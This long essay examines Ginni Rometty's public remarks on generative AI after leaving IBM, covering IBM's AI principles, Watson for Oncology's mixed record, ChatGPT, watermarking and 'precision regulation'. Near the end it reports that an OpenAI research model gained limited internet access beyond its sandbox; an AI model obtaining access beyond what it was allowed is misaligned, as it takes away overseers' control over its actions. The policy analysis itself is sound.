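# Ginni Rometty on generative AI after IBM

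## Rometty, IBM's AI principles and the record of her later remarks

Ginni Rometty ran IBM from 2012 to 2020 and was the first woman to lead the company. She studied engineering and computer science at Northwestern University, worked at General Motors for a few years and then joined IBM, where her career lasted nearly forty years, according to Associated Press' *Former IBM CEO on AI, layoffs, women leaders in tech*. Shortly before she took over, IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions, and while she was chief executive, IBM sold AI to hospitals and businesses under the Watson name. She later co-founded and co-chaired OneTen, a coalition of employers that aims to hire and promote Black Americans without four-year degrees. Her memoir, "Good Power", came out in March 2023.

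By then the public was arguing about generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The program answers a user's typed question or instruction by composing a reply piece by piece, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. It can write a haiku or a term paper in seconds. This process does not guarantee that the reply is true, and a wrong answer is written as confidently as a right one. In February 2023 the Associated Press photographed fifth-graders in Lexington, Kentucky, who had each summarised a text about Muhammad Ali and were trying to identify which summary came from ChatGPT.

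Rometty came to this debate with a position that IBM had already put in writing.

### IBM's AI principles, 2017 and 2018

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017, Rometty presented three principles for what IBM then called cognitive systems. Zillman reported in *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover* (2017) that she disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because it "carries some baggage with it". The full text of the principles is in IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, under the headings purpose, transparency and skills.

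Under purpose, IBM said its AI was meant to "augment human intelligence". Rometty has kept this idea of augmentation ever since, holding that AI should help people do their work better instead of replacing them. IBM also predicted that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", and said that the products and processes containing them "will and should remain within human control". Under transparency, IBM promised to make clear when and why it was applying AI, where the main data and expertise came from, and how it had trained its systems. It also assured clients that they owned their own business models and intellectual property. Under skills, IBM said it would help students, workers and citizens learn to use cognitive systems and to do the new kinds of work it expected to emerge.

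A second list followed, the Principles for Trust and Transparency, which IBM dates to May 2018. It also has three headings. In the full text, IBM states that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, that "data and insights belong to their creator", and that new technology, including AI, "must be transparent and explainable".

The 2018 text omits the forecast about consciousness and the line about human control. It adds the words "not replace", though Rometty had already given that assurance aloud at Davos, when the CNN host Fareed Zakaria asked her what humans would do if a computer could do so much. Skills no longer had its own heading and was covered under augmentation. The material on skills also shifted from IBM's own duties towards public policy. IBM asked governments to align education with the skills in demand and to support retraining, and it opposed taxing automation.

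Data ownership, which took up a single line in 2017, became a whole principle, with long passages on privacy, encryption and government access. The principle's heading is broader than its detailed text, in which the "creator" is an IBM client, a company whose data IBM stores or processes. The text does not cover a novelist whose published work ends up in a chatbot's training data, and the rights of such authors became one of the main disputes over generative AI a few years later.

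The most important addition was explainability, the ability to show how an AI system arrived at an answer. IBM wrote that AI must have this property if people are to use it for important decisions. The detailed commitment is weaker than the heading. IBM promised to make clear its "firm support" for policies that ensure people understand how a system reached a conclusion, but did not promise that every IBM product would meet that standard. The 2018 text also addresses bias, which the 2017 list left out. IBM conceded that nobody can fully eliminate bias and accepted an obligation to keep testing for it. Neither list sets a measure of success for the AI commitments or names anyone outside IBM to check them.

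IBM still had the 2018 principles online in May 2026, after Rometty's time in charge, and had added its newer AI line, watsonx, to the text. An October 2026 version of a separate IBM page on responsible technology keeps augmentation and transparency as headings but replaces ownership with "responsible data governance". Explanations are no longer mentioned in a heading and appear instead in the text under transparency.

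### "Good Power" and good tech

Rometty's book is part memoir and part management advice. She defines good power as doing hard things in a positive way, which for her means facing conflict with respect and settling for progress over perfection, as she told an audience in Northwestern University's *A Fireside Chat with Ginni Rometty* (2023). In a talk at the bank Goldman Sachs she listed the book's five principles:

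- Be in service of something, as a good waiter cares whether the diners enjoy their evening and does more than bring the food.
- Build belief, by appealing to people's hearts as well as their heads, so that they go willingly where they would not naturally go.
- Be willing to change everything, but know what should endure.
- Be a steward of good tech.
- Be resilient, through one's relationships and one's own attitude.

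She told the audience that the principles are hindsight, "all revisionist history", and that she did not know them at the time.

Rometty uses "good tech" to mean technology whose benefits and harms people manage together from the start. She extends the duty to manage both to any company that uses technology, including those that make none. Her clearest example, in the Masters of Scale podcast interview *Embrace tension*, is quantum computing. Quantum computers can in principle break traditional encryption, so while IBM was working on the machines, it also developed encryption that would withstand them. In the Associated Press interview, she contrasted this approach with the usual order, in which everyone celebrates a new technology and notices the damage only afterwards.

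The quantum case is an easy one, though, because researchers knew years ahead exactly what the harm would be, the remedy was technical, and the machines were too weak to do the damage in the meantime. With ChatGPT she worried about misinformation, a vaguer harm that arrived with the product. Her definition covers when a company should think about harm, but not how much harm is too much or who should decide. It is also not an argument for holding a technology back, since she said at Goldman Sachs that she had tried to stop technology trends she disliked and had found it "impossible".

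She set out the idea in a Harvard Business Review article, *How Leaders Can Be Stewards of "Good Tech"* (Rometty, 2023). The University of Auckland's summary of the article includes augmentation, transparency about training and the principle that data belongs to its creator, all from IBM's 2018 list of principles.

### The record of her remarks

Most of Rometty's recorded remarks on generative AI date from March to November 2023, and she made much of this commentary while publicizing her book. Masters of Scale released its 26-minute interview on 2 March. The Associated Press published its interview on 27 March, with two of the five questions about AI. *Cultivating good power with longtime IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2023), a 34-minute episode of the psychologist Adam Grant's podcast ReThinking, came out on 9 May and was from an event at the Wharton business school. Rometty spoke at Goldman Sachs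 with the bank's chief executive, David Solomon, on 15 May. Northwestern published its conversation with her on 28 September without giving the date of the event.

The two items from November are articles. *Generative AI is the major turning point in skills-first hiring* (Thier, 2023) is a Fortune news article about hiring people for their skills instead of their degrees. The Harvard Business Review article of 29 November is the only item in this group with Rometty's byline. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *IBM CEO on Leadership, Power, and Adversity* is unlike the other interviews. It lasts nearly two hours and includes about twenty minutes on Watson.

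The Goldman Sachs transcript is wrongly dated 15 May 2022. Goldman Sachs's page for the episode gives the recording date as 15 May 2023, which fits the conversation better because Rometty discusses ChatGPT, released six months after the date on the transcript. Solomon also introduces "Good Power" as a bestseller and counts twelve years from 2011 to the day of the talk.

Her exact wording is less certain than the dates. The Associated Press interview was edited, according to a note on another printing of it (Liedtke, in *AI and technology*). The Masters of Scale transcript was machine-generated and only partly corrected. Goldman Sachs published its talk as both a transcript and an article, and the two differ. In the transcript, Rometty says that AI will be "a trust and people issue" and that she is completely convinced of it. The article adds "particularly as we tackle problems of importance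 and personal impact" to the quotation, which narrows the claim considerably. The two versions also differ on watermarks. In the transcript, she wants ChatGPT's output to carry a mark so that a professor can recognise a machine-written paper, but in the article the mark goes on the information that such tools take in. The transcript contains errors, and the bank warns that it may differ from the audio, but it is the safer guide to what she meant.

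Her figures also need checking. She told Masters of Scale that ChatGPT had reached a million people in five days, which is correct. Ten weeks later, at Goldman Sachs, she said it had reached 100 million in five days, but that took about two months. She told the Associated Press that employers ask for a degree that the work does not require in half of good jobs, and told Masters of Scale that they do so in almost three quarters of jobs. These are ordinary slips for someone talking without notes, but they are a reason not to rest an argument on a number that only she supplies. Her recollection that she was talking about AI ethics "a decade ago" and that nobody cared is also hard to confirm, since IBM's first published list of AI principles was six years old when she said it.

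Short promotional interviews are good evidence of what a person wants to be known for saying. Rometty told three interviewers within eleven weeks that AI was more a matter of people and trust than of technology, so this was almost certainly her message. The repetition does not make the message more likely to be correct, because it comes from one speaker drawing on the same stories. Her hosts seldom pressed her, and several had ties to her. Goldman Sachs was a member of OneTen. She was vice chair of Northwestern's trustees, and the university's president remarked on stage that he now worked for her. *A Conversation with Ginni Rometty, Former Chair, President and CEO of IBM* (2023) comes from Teneo, an advisory firm where she was a senior adviser. Her account of Watson's lessons poses a further difficulty because she oversaw the product's sale.

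Remarks from after 2023 are scarce, and several that look recent are not:

- CUNY TV's *Ginni Rometty, 'Good Power'* (2024) first aired in March 2024, a year after the taping.
- SHRM's *People + Strategy Podcast with Ginni Rometty, former CEO of IBM* (2024) is a recording from a conference in 2023.
- *Ginni Rometty on Good Power* (2025) is a talk from 23 March 2023 that a website listed under September 2025.
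- Connley, in *Ginni Rometty on the Key to Being an Innovative Leader*, accompanies an awards programme of 2024 but draws at least partly on a conversation from the year before.

Nearly all of Rometty's available later remarks are reactions to ChatGPT in its first year, and it would be a mistake to read them as her opinion of the AI systems of late 2026. The main exception is Aurora Live's *The Role of a Leader is to Paint Reality But Give Hope* (2025), an event organiser's edited summary of an undated interview, posted in March, in which she repeats the case for augmentation and approves of the European Union's AI Act. Other late remarks may well exist.

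## Why she called generative AI a problem of trust

When the Associated Press asked Rometty in March 2023 about AI and ChatGPT, she said that AI is "a people and trust issue" rather than a technology issue. She said she had learned this in the early days of AI, when IBM was trying to get doctors to use Watson for cancer care. Her claim is mostly that a system can work well enough and still fail because its intended users will not rely on it.

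### What she means by trust

Rometty uses "trust" to mean several things. In the Northwestern University conversation, she said the outcome would depend on whether people can trust AI to be accurate, free of bias and explainable, and on whether they trust that they will have a better future.

Accuracy is the most straightforward of these, and most of her complaints about ChatGPT are about it. On bias, she told the Goldman Sachs audience that IBM had once tried to use Wikipedia to get Watson to answer a question in a more conservative or more liberal way. She took the failure of that attempt as a sign of how much depends on who trains a system. Explainability, one of IBM's principles since 2018, matters to her mainly where professionals use AI for important questions. They will not accept a "black box", a system that gives answers without showing how it reached them.

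Confidence in the future concerns a person's prospects rather than the machine. In *How IBM responded to the Snowden revelations with 'good power'*, an excerpt from her book, Rometty argues that society gives a business a licence to operate and can revoke it. Her example is Edward Snowden's 2013 leak about American surveillance. She writes that IBM had no connection with the programme, but foreign governments still rang to ask whether their data was safe, and in March 2014 IBM published a letter to reassure them. Trust in this sense is close to reputation, since IBM could lose it because of what other organisations did.

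Accuracy, bias and explainability, which Rometty groups under trust, are technical matters that engineers can measure and, to a degree, improve. Her contrast between trust and technology works only where the technology is already good enough and people wrongly hold back from using it. She believes this happened with Watson.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. For each patient, the program sorted possible treatments into three groups: recommended, for consideration and not recommended.

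As Rometty tells it, doctors badly wanted such a tool because they had more data than they could make sense of. Once they had the tool, they disliked getting answers without an explanation. They asked why they should follow a system trained by a single hospital when they had their own protocols. A doctor already working 80 hours had no time for an added tool, and IBM learned that it had to redesign the work instead of putting AI on top of it. Doctors also objected that the program could be wrong 20% of the time. Rometty responded on Masters of Scale that human doctors make mistakes 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the disease, but that people expect a machine to be 100% right on an important problem. She gave no source for the range.

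Rometty made this argument most strongly at a human resources conference in 2023. In the recording, SHRM's *Ginni Rometty on Using "Good Power" to Lead Positive Change*, she says that "the technology was better than the doctors" but did not take off because the doctors did not trust it.

The published studies do not support that. They measured how often Watson's advice matched the decision of a hospital's multidisciplinary team, a group of specialists who settle on a treatment together. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients. Eight of the studies allowed a broad comparison, and in 81.52% of their cases the team chose a treatment that Watson had recommended or listed for consideration. Across all nine studies, the team chose a treatment from Watson's "recommended"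 group in 52.74% of cases. Agreement also varied by disease and stage. In the broad comparison, it was 94% for rectal cancer in stages I to III but 42% for stage IV stomach cancer.

Results for the same disease could differ widely between studies. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement among 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* found 66.9% agreement among 175 patients, and in a fifth of the cases the team chose a treatment that Watson advised against.

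None of these figures can show that Watson was better than the doctors, because the studies score it by how often it agreed with the team's decision. A recommendation that improved on that decision would lower the score just as a mistake would. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare how patients fared, ideally in a randomised trial, and none of the nine pooled studies was one. Not every disagreement was an error. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* notes that regional guidelines often explained the differences in Thailand, while in one Chinese review the main reason was cost.

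The doctors had reason to ask about Memorial Sloan Kettering, because a treatment that suits a New York hospital may be unaffordable elsewhere or go against local guidelines. Rometty recalled being a little surprised by the question, since she thought training by that hospital was surely a good thing.

Reporting by the medical news site STAT was more damaging. In 2017 it found that Watson's recommendations came from human trainers, who told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics, rather than from its own analysis of medical data, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A year later STAT obtained internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments,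 STAT report finds*, the slides blamed IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering for training the program on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, and on the advice of a few specialists. Healthcare Dive adds that the slides raised serious questions about "the underlying technology".

IBM disputed this account. In *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, Morris (2018) quotes the company as saying that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products and that it had issued 11 software releases in the past year. Morris also reports that no patients were harmed. Still, by 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their oncology projects with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M.

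Strickland (2019) reported in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* that Watson also struggled to make sense of medical text in many applications. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Strickland that AI systems could not understand ambiguity in such documents and missed subtle clues that a doctor would notice.

The doctors had good reasons for at least some of their distrust. Better explanations might even have increased it by showing that the recommendations often reflected the preferences of a few specialists in New York. Rometty partly concedes this when she lists "garbage in, garbage out" among her lessons from Watson, since that is a lesson about technology. Her remarks on workload and on tolerance for machine error, which she repeated in the Aurora Live interview published in 2025, may well be right. But Watson is a poor example of good technology failing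 for lack of trust, because nobody has shown that the technology was good enough.

### The release of ChatGPT

Rometty said she was disappointed by how OpenAI released ChatGPT, because she thought there had been time to learn from earlier AI. She was most bothered that it gave wrong answers with authority. When she first used it, she asked who her husband, Mark Rometty, is, and it produced three pages about how he had run IBM. She also said ChatGPT had wrongly described a friend's husband as a professor of engineering at the University of Alabama. That friend runs Lockheed Martin.

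ChatGPT probably made the mistake about Mark Rometty because it composes likely text, and the name Rometty mostly appears near IBM. A private person with a famous surname is a hard test, so the story doesn't show how often ChatGPT was wrong, but it is a fair example of how confident ChatGPT sounded.

Rometty feared that people would stop checking the answers generative AI gave them. At the human resources conference, she compared ChatGPT with Google Maps. She said people used to check Google's directions against a map, but now they would follow them into the ocean. By her account, doctors trusted Watson too little, while the public trusts ChatGPT too much. Calling both a trust issue hides that they need opposite remedies. A company that only tried to increase trust in its chatbot would make people even less likely to check its answers.

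She also worried about misinformation, which she said "the bad guys" were already putting into AI systems. According to Goldman Sachs's article on her talk, she thought the new tools were scraping public material without rigour, whereas IBM had trained the early Watson to scrutinise its sources.

Rometty told Northwestern that ChatGPT's release was perhaps not the safest because "expectations weren't properly set". She acknowledged to Masters of Scale that OpenAI's chief executive had warned people not to use it for anything important yet. But the program's confident tone and its spread to roughly 100 million users in two months worked against that warning.

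IBM had also set expectations badly, and Rometty was partly responsible. At Davos in January 2017, she predicted that Watson would know the causes of 80% of the world's cancers by the end of the year (World Economic Forum, 2017). IBM executives told STAT that same year that Watson would soon offer treatment advice for 12 cancers that make up 80% of the world's cases. She had probably garbled this much smaller claim, but her audience heard that IBM would soon explain most cancer. In January 2019 she said that Watson for Oncology was doing "very well" (*IBM CEO*, Becker's Hospital Review), and a month later *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (Lashinsky, 2019) quoted her as saying "We never overpromised". Her criticism of OpenAI is sound, but it would be more convincing if she had admitted that IBM made the same mistake.

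### Watermarks

Rometty considered her one technical proposal, the watermark that would alert professors to machine-written papers, simple to implement. Watermarking text is fairly hard because the mark has to lie in the choice of words. In the usual method, a secret key determines which of the likely next words the program favours. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words and find more of them than chance would produce. Detection needs a reasonably long passage with some freedom in the wording, so it works badly on short factual answers. Paraphrasing or translating the text weakens the mark.

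Progress since 2023 has been partial. Google puts such a watermark in text from its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) reports a test on nearly 20 million replies, in which users rated marked and unmarked replies about equally. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but was holding it back, partly because people could evade it by having another model reword the text. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect. Even so, a professor cannot conclude that a person wrote an essay just because it has no watermark.

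A watermark would also do little about the errors that troubled her, such as three false pages on Mark Rometty's career at IBM, because it shows where a text came from, not whether it is true.

### A film and a cancer treatment

Rometty told Northwestern that a wrong answer does not matter if the question is what film to see, but it does if the question is your cancer treatment. Even at the same error rate, mistakes about treatment do more harm and are harder to catch in time. Suppose a system is wrong one time in ten at both tasks. Out of 100 film recommendations, ten lead to a dull evening. The viewers find out within the hour, lose very little and take the next recommendation less seriously. Out of 100 treatment recommendations, ten are wrong for the patient. If the doctors follow them, it may take months for anyone to notice, and nobody can undo the treatment.

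This explains why people demand more of AI in medicine than in entertainment, but not why they should demand more of a machine than of a doctor. Rometty treats that higher demand as a fact about human psychology, but there are some good reasons for it. For example, a doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, while a fault in a program can recur in every hospital that uses it.

The overall error rate also doesn't measure how useful a tool is as a second opinion. If the doctor and the machine are wrong in the same ten cases out of 100, the machine adds nothing. If each is wrong in ten cases with no overlap, they disagree in 20, and the machine helps only if the doctor can tell which of them is right. An explanation can help with that by giving the doctor something to check.

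The contrast is harder to apply to ChatGPT. IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals for one purpose, and everyone involved knew what was at stake. A general chatbot will suggest a film and discuss chemotherapy in the same window and tone, so the user has to decide how much to check each answer. Rometty's solution is to set rules for particular uses.

### Her advice to companies

Rometty told the bankers at Goldman Sachs to "be very careful right now" because their brand was at stake. She said trust is "built by the drop, withdrawn in buckets", and she thinks people forgive a start-up more readily than a large established company. As an example, her host at Masters of Scale said everyone loved playing with ChatGPT until it became part of Microsoft's search engine Bing and people began to complain.

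She advised starting with very simple tasks, using AI as an assistant and keeping a person involved. She followed this advice herself when ChatGPT wrote a toast for her husband's 70th birthday. She improved the draft and told the guests where it had come from.

She also warned companies not to train such a system on secret information, because they would lose control of that information and give up their intellectual property. This was good advice for anyone pasting trade secrets into the free version of ChatGPT, but it applies less to the services that AI companies sell to businesses. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI stopped training by default on data that customers sent through its API. Customers still have to trust the provider to keep its word and protect their data.

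In the same answer she said she worried about dominance, since the model "sits in the hands of a few people". She did not elaborate, but the worry bears on trust because a company that builds on someone else's model inherits errors and biases it did not create. Companies can now download many capable models and run them on their own computers, which helps with confidential data. But few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so her worry still applies.

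In a November 2023 Harvard Business Review article, Rometty turns the advice into three duties for companies: build trust, champion inclusion and diversity of ideas, and prepare society for a digital economy. To build trust, she asks companies to be open about the purpose and risks of their AI and to publish clear principles. She also asks chief executives of big companies to educate governments about technology. She argues that inclusion affects accuracy because a narrow group of designers can distort an AI system's predictions. The article's abstract gives generative AI as a reason for companies to take responsibility, but the three duties are older. In her book, she describes them as her aims for IBM while she ran it.

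### Use without trust

The adoption of ChatGPT is the most obvious evidence against Rometty's claim, because it shows that people don't insist on explanations before using AI. ChatGPT made things up and could not reliably show how it had reached an answer, yet by her own figure it had about 150 million users within months. More than a billion people now use AI. Chatbots readily give reasons for their answers, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match how the model arrived at the answer.

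Rometty could reply that people can use AI without trusting it. They will use a tool they only half believe if it is quick and its mistakes do them little harm. Surveys support this distinction. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 2025 Developer Survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it.

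American polls from 2026 show unease about where AI is heading. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC put the share at 64%. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls did not measure whether people believe a chatbot's answers, but they make Rometty's worry about confidence in the future look well founded.

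However, the reply weakens Rometty's lesson from Watson that distrust prevents adoption, since hundreds of millions of people would be using AI that they do not trust. The lesson may still hold in hospitals and banks, where mistakes do more harm. Elsewhere, careless use seems to be the greater danger. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking it.

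Wrong answers also remain an engineering problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it does not have the right answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

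These rates cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. If a model answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 18 wrong answers and 12 "I don't know" responses, while a rate of 4% would mean about one wrong answer and 29 "I don't know" responses. Rometty ran into this kind of confident guessing when she asked about her husband. Leading models differ so much in how often they guess that a company worried about trust could start by choosing one that responds "I don't know" instead.

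## Regulating uses of AI instead of the technology

Rometty thinks governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself, because the same chatbot will discuss both films and chemotherapy. She told the Associated Press in March 2023 that this was "something I call 'precision regulation'". IBM had already been using the phrase for almost four years, and at first it had little to do with AI.

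### Precision regulation before ChatGPT

In Brussels in November 2018, Rometty asked for "a regulatory scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Fortune, 2018). She wanted governments to deal with the big consumer platforms without hurting companies like IBM that sell to other businesses.

IBM introduced the phrase "precision regulation" in a July 2019 post about illegal online content, using it to mean laws "tailored to hold companies more accountable, without becoming over-broad" or hindering innovation. The post was about Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users publish. IBM wanted companies to earn that protection by taking reasonable care to curb unlawful use. This duty would apply only to firms that make material public and can moderate it, which again left out most of IBM's business.

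Rometty used the phrase herself that October at a conference held by the software company Box. She backed a national privacy law for consumers but said legislators "don't understand the difference in consumer and business to business", according to Verdict. She feared they would stop companies from sending their own data across borders and wanted rules aimed at "where there's been misuse".

IBM applied the idea to AI a month later in *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, an essay that Dawn (2019) covered. The essay distinguishes face detection, which finds a face in a picture, from authentication, which compares a face with one stored profile, and matching, which searches a database for a person. IBM opposed city bans on government use of the technology because it thought a smartphone and a police body camera should not be treated alike. It proposed forbidding mass surveillance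 and racial profiling, requiring consent before a company used someone's face to confirm their identity, and making police forces publish reports on their use of the technology.

IBM also asked the United States to add face-matching products to its export control list. That comes close to regulating the technology, since the control would apply before any foreign buyer had used a product and would depend partly on what the product can do.

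### The January 2020 paper

Rometty hosted the launch of the IBM Policy Lab, the company's new think tank, at Davos in January 2020. Ahead of the event, the lab released IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. Its authors, Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, proposed five duties for companies that provide AI systems or own the ones in use:

- Appoint a lead AI ethics official who answers for compliance inside the company.
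- Assess each system's risk from its intended use, its degree of automation and how heavily people rely on it. For high-risk uses, keep a detailed assessment that others can audit.
- Disclose what a system is for, though not its source code or trade secrets.
- Explain how and why a system reached a conclusion that could seriously affect someone, and keep audit trails for the training data.
- Test for bias, robustness and security, both before sale and once the system is in use.

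The duties become stricter as the risk rises, but the paper is vague about which duties would be law. Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that governments could encourage good testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", by relying on agreed standards. They also suggested some protection from liability for companies that certify to those standards. IBM's press release, reprinted in MC Press Online's *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*, is tougher than the paper because it adds government spot checks for higher-risk uses.

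IBM also had a defensive motive. *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) reports that IBM's policy chief said proposing rules was a way to avoid more prescriptive, top-down regulation. In a poll that IBM sponsored and published, 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation, and fewer than 10% supported broad regulation. The term "precision regulation" probably increased support for that option because it sounds favorable.

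### Her argument in 2023

Rometty first questions whether lawmakers understand AI, asking the Associated Press, "In fairness to lawmakers, do you think they really understand this?" She had made the same complaint about business data in 2019. Even if she is right, lawmakers' ignorance is a poor reason to regulate uses instead of the technology, because legislators who don't understand a language model would still have to decide what it may do in a hospital or a bank. Her case is better if agencies that already know hospitals and banks write the rules. But a new agency of AI specialists would also address the ignorance, and IBM opposed creating one.

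She then warns that governments will lose AI's benefits in trying to control it, and compares this to amputating an arm because a finger hurts. The comparison assumes that the source of the harm is already known, but nobody knows in advance where a new technology with thousands of uses will cause harm, which is a reason to examine the whole technology. It also implies that regulation takes something away, although a duty to test or document a model removes nothing from it.

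Rometty also argues that nobody can stop development. Asked about government regulation at Northwestern University, she favoured "some" but said of halting development, "You can't." At Goldman Sachs she said that anyone who tried would be "waved right over" and that "the bad guys will go faster". As evidence, she cites her own failure to hold back technology trends and the speed at which ChatGPT spread, noting that Netflix took three and a half years to reach a million users. How fast people took up a finished product is little evidence of whether a company can stop training the next one.

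The point about bad actors is more serious, because a halt that only law-abiding developers observe would give the others time to catch up. But that argument applies only to bad actors who develop models. Rometty immediately turned to people who spread misinformation, and they can do that with existing models, whether or not anyone trains a better one.

She also argues that the same technology does good and harm, as a knife does. This is true, but governments regulate some dual-use goods directly. They license explosives and test medicines before sale, because punishing misuse afterwards would be too late. The comparison with a knife holds only if the worst misuse of AI would do about as limited harm as the misuse of a knife.

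Rometty concludes that government should say where people may and may not use AI. Her example is face recognition. Most people don't mind using their face to unlock a phone, but she expected her audience to reject the technology for racial profiling. Both cases appear in IBM's 2019 essay.

Face recognition is easier to separate by use than generative AI. Unlocking a phone needs only authentication, while police searches rely on matching. These can be separate products, so a law can restrict one without affecting the other. But the same chatbot model helps customers write to their bank and fraudsters write to those customers.

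### What IBM told the Senate

Rometty's position on regulation changed very little after ChatGPT. The phrase, the doubts about lawmakers and the face recognition example all date from before 2020. She told Northwestern that AI, more than any other current technology, needs people to govern it, but in her 2023 interviews she left out the specific duties in the Policy Lab paper. She still wanted AI to be explainable and free of bias, but as conditions for trust instead of legal requirements. She may not have changed her mind, since short interviews leave little room for policy detail. The bigger problem is that she didn't name any use of ChatGPT that a government should forbid.

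IBM was more specific on 16 May 2023, the day after Rometty spoke at Goldman Sachs, when its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, testified before a Senate subcommittee. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023) uses a wrench as its example instead of a knife. A wrench can assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for desks and airplanes depend on their use and not mainly on the wrench. Montgomery had also co-written the face recognition essay.

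Montgomery asked Congress to define high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face lighter rules than a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or jobs. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI and, for higher-risk uses, carry out impact assessments that included tests for bias. Her proposal was stricter than the 2020 paper's, which sought to promote testing without new AI-specific requirements.

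However, the duty to explain is missing from Montgomery's testimony and from the list of policies she sent the senators in June, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023). In her last letter to investors as chief executive, Rometty had still written that AI should be "open, transparent and explainable". IBM gave the senators no reason for the omission. A legal duty to explain would have been awkward for IBM's own products, because language models cannot reliably explain their own answers and IBM had announced watsonx, its platform for such models, a week before the hearing.

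Montgomery, too, went beyond regulating uses. She wanted the law to make developers disclose how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on, regardless of what the model is for.

IBM had already gone further in its own business. In June 2020, two months after Rometty stepped down as chief executive, the company announced that it was giving up its general-purpose face recognition products. Seven months earlier, it had called blanket bans "neither helpful nor practical". Montgomery told the senators that IBM's ethics board had considered the technology's risk and the public debate about it. The decision suggests that IBM did not think rules on uses were enough to make this technology safe to sell, though a company may drop a product without wanting to outlaw it.

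### Models with no single use

Rules about uses are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it has no specific use. The risk assessment in IBM's 2020 paper begins with a system's intended use, so the developer of a model like GPT-4 could hardly complete it. The assessment would fall to the thousands of companies that build products on the model, most of which cannot inspect its training. If the model invents legal cases, every law firm using it has to discover the fault separately, and none can fix it at the source.

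Montgomery wrote that rules should target "those entities that are best equipped to remediate problems". For a fault that a model carries into every product, that is usually the company that trained it, so IBM's own principle suggests regulating the developer. A model is also more like an airplane's engine than the wrench used to build it, because it is a working part of the finished product, and aviation regulators certify engines as well as aircraft.

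Some dangers arise before a model has any customers. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that one of its research models had gained limited internet access that September. A rule about how hospitals or banks may use AI would not have prevented it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at the same Senate hearing as Montgomery and proposed regulating models. BNN Bloomberg (2023) contrasted his call for government intervention with IBM's focus on how people use AI tools. Altman suggested requiring licences and tests for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). OpenAI had an interest in this too, since licences can keep new competitors out.

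The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made a more drastic proposal. Published in March, it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories, Fortune (2023) reported. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose it if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit.

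Rometty was probably thinking of this letter when she told Goldman Sachs that "some people" had thought of stopping AI. But the signatories did not ask OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, and they said they did not want to pause AI development in general. The labs did not pause, and Montgomery rejected the proposal at the Senate because "these systems are within our control today".

The European Union regulates both uses of AI and models. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems mostly by use. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, which were still going on when ChatGPT appeared. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than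 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

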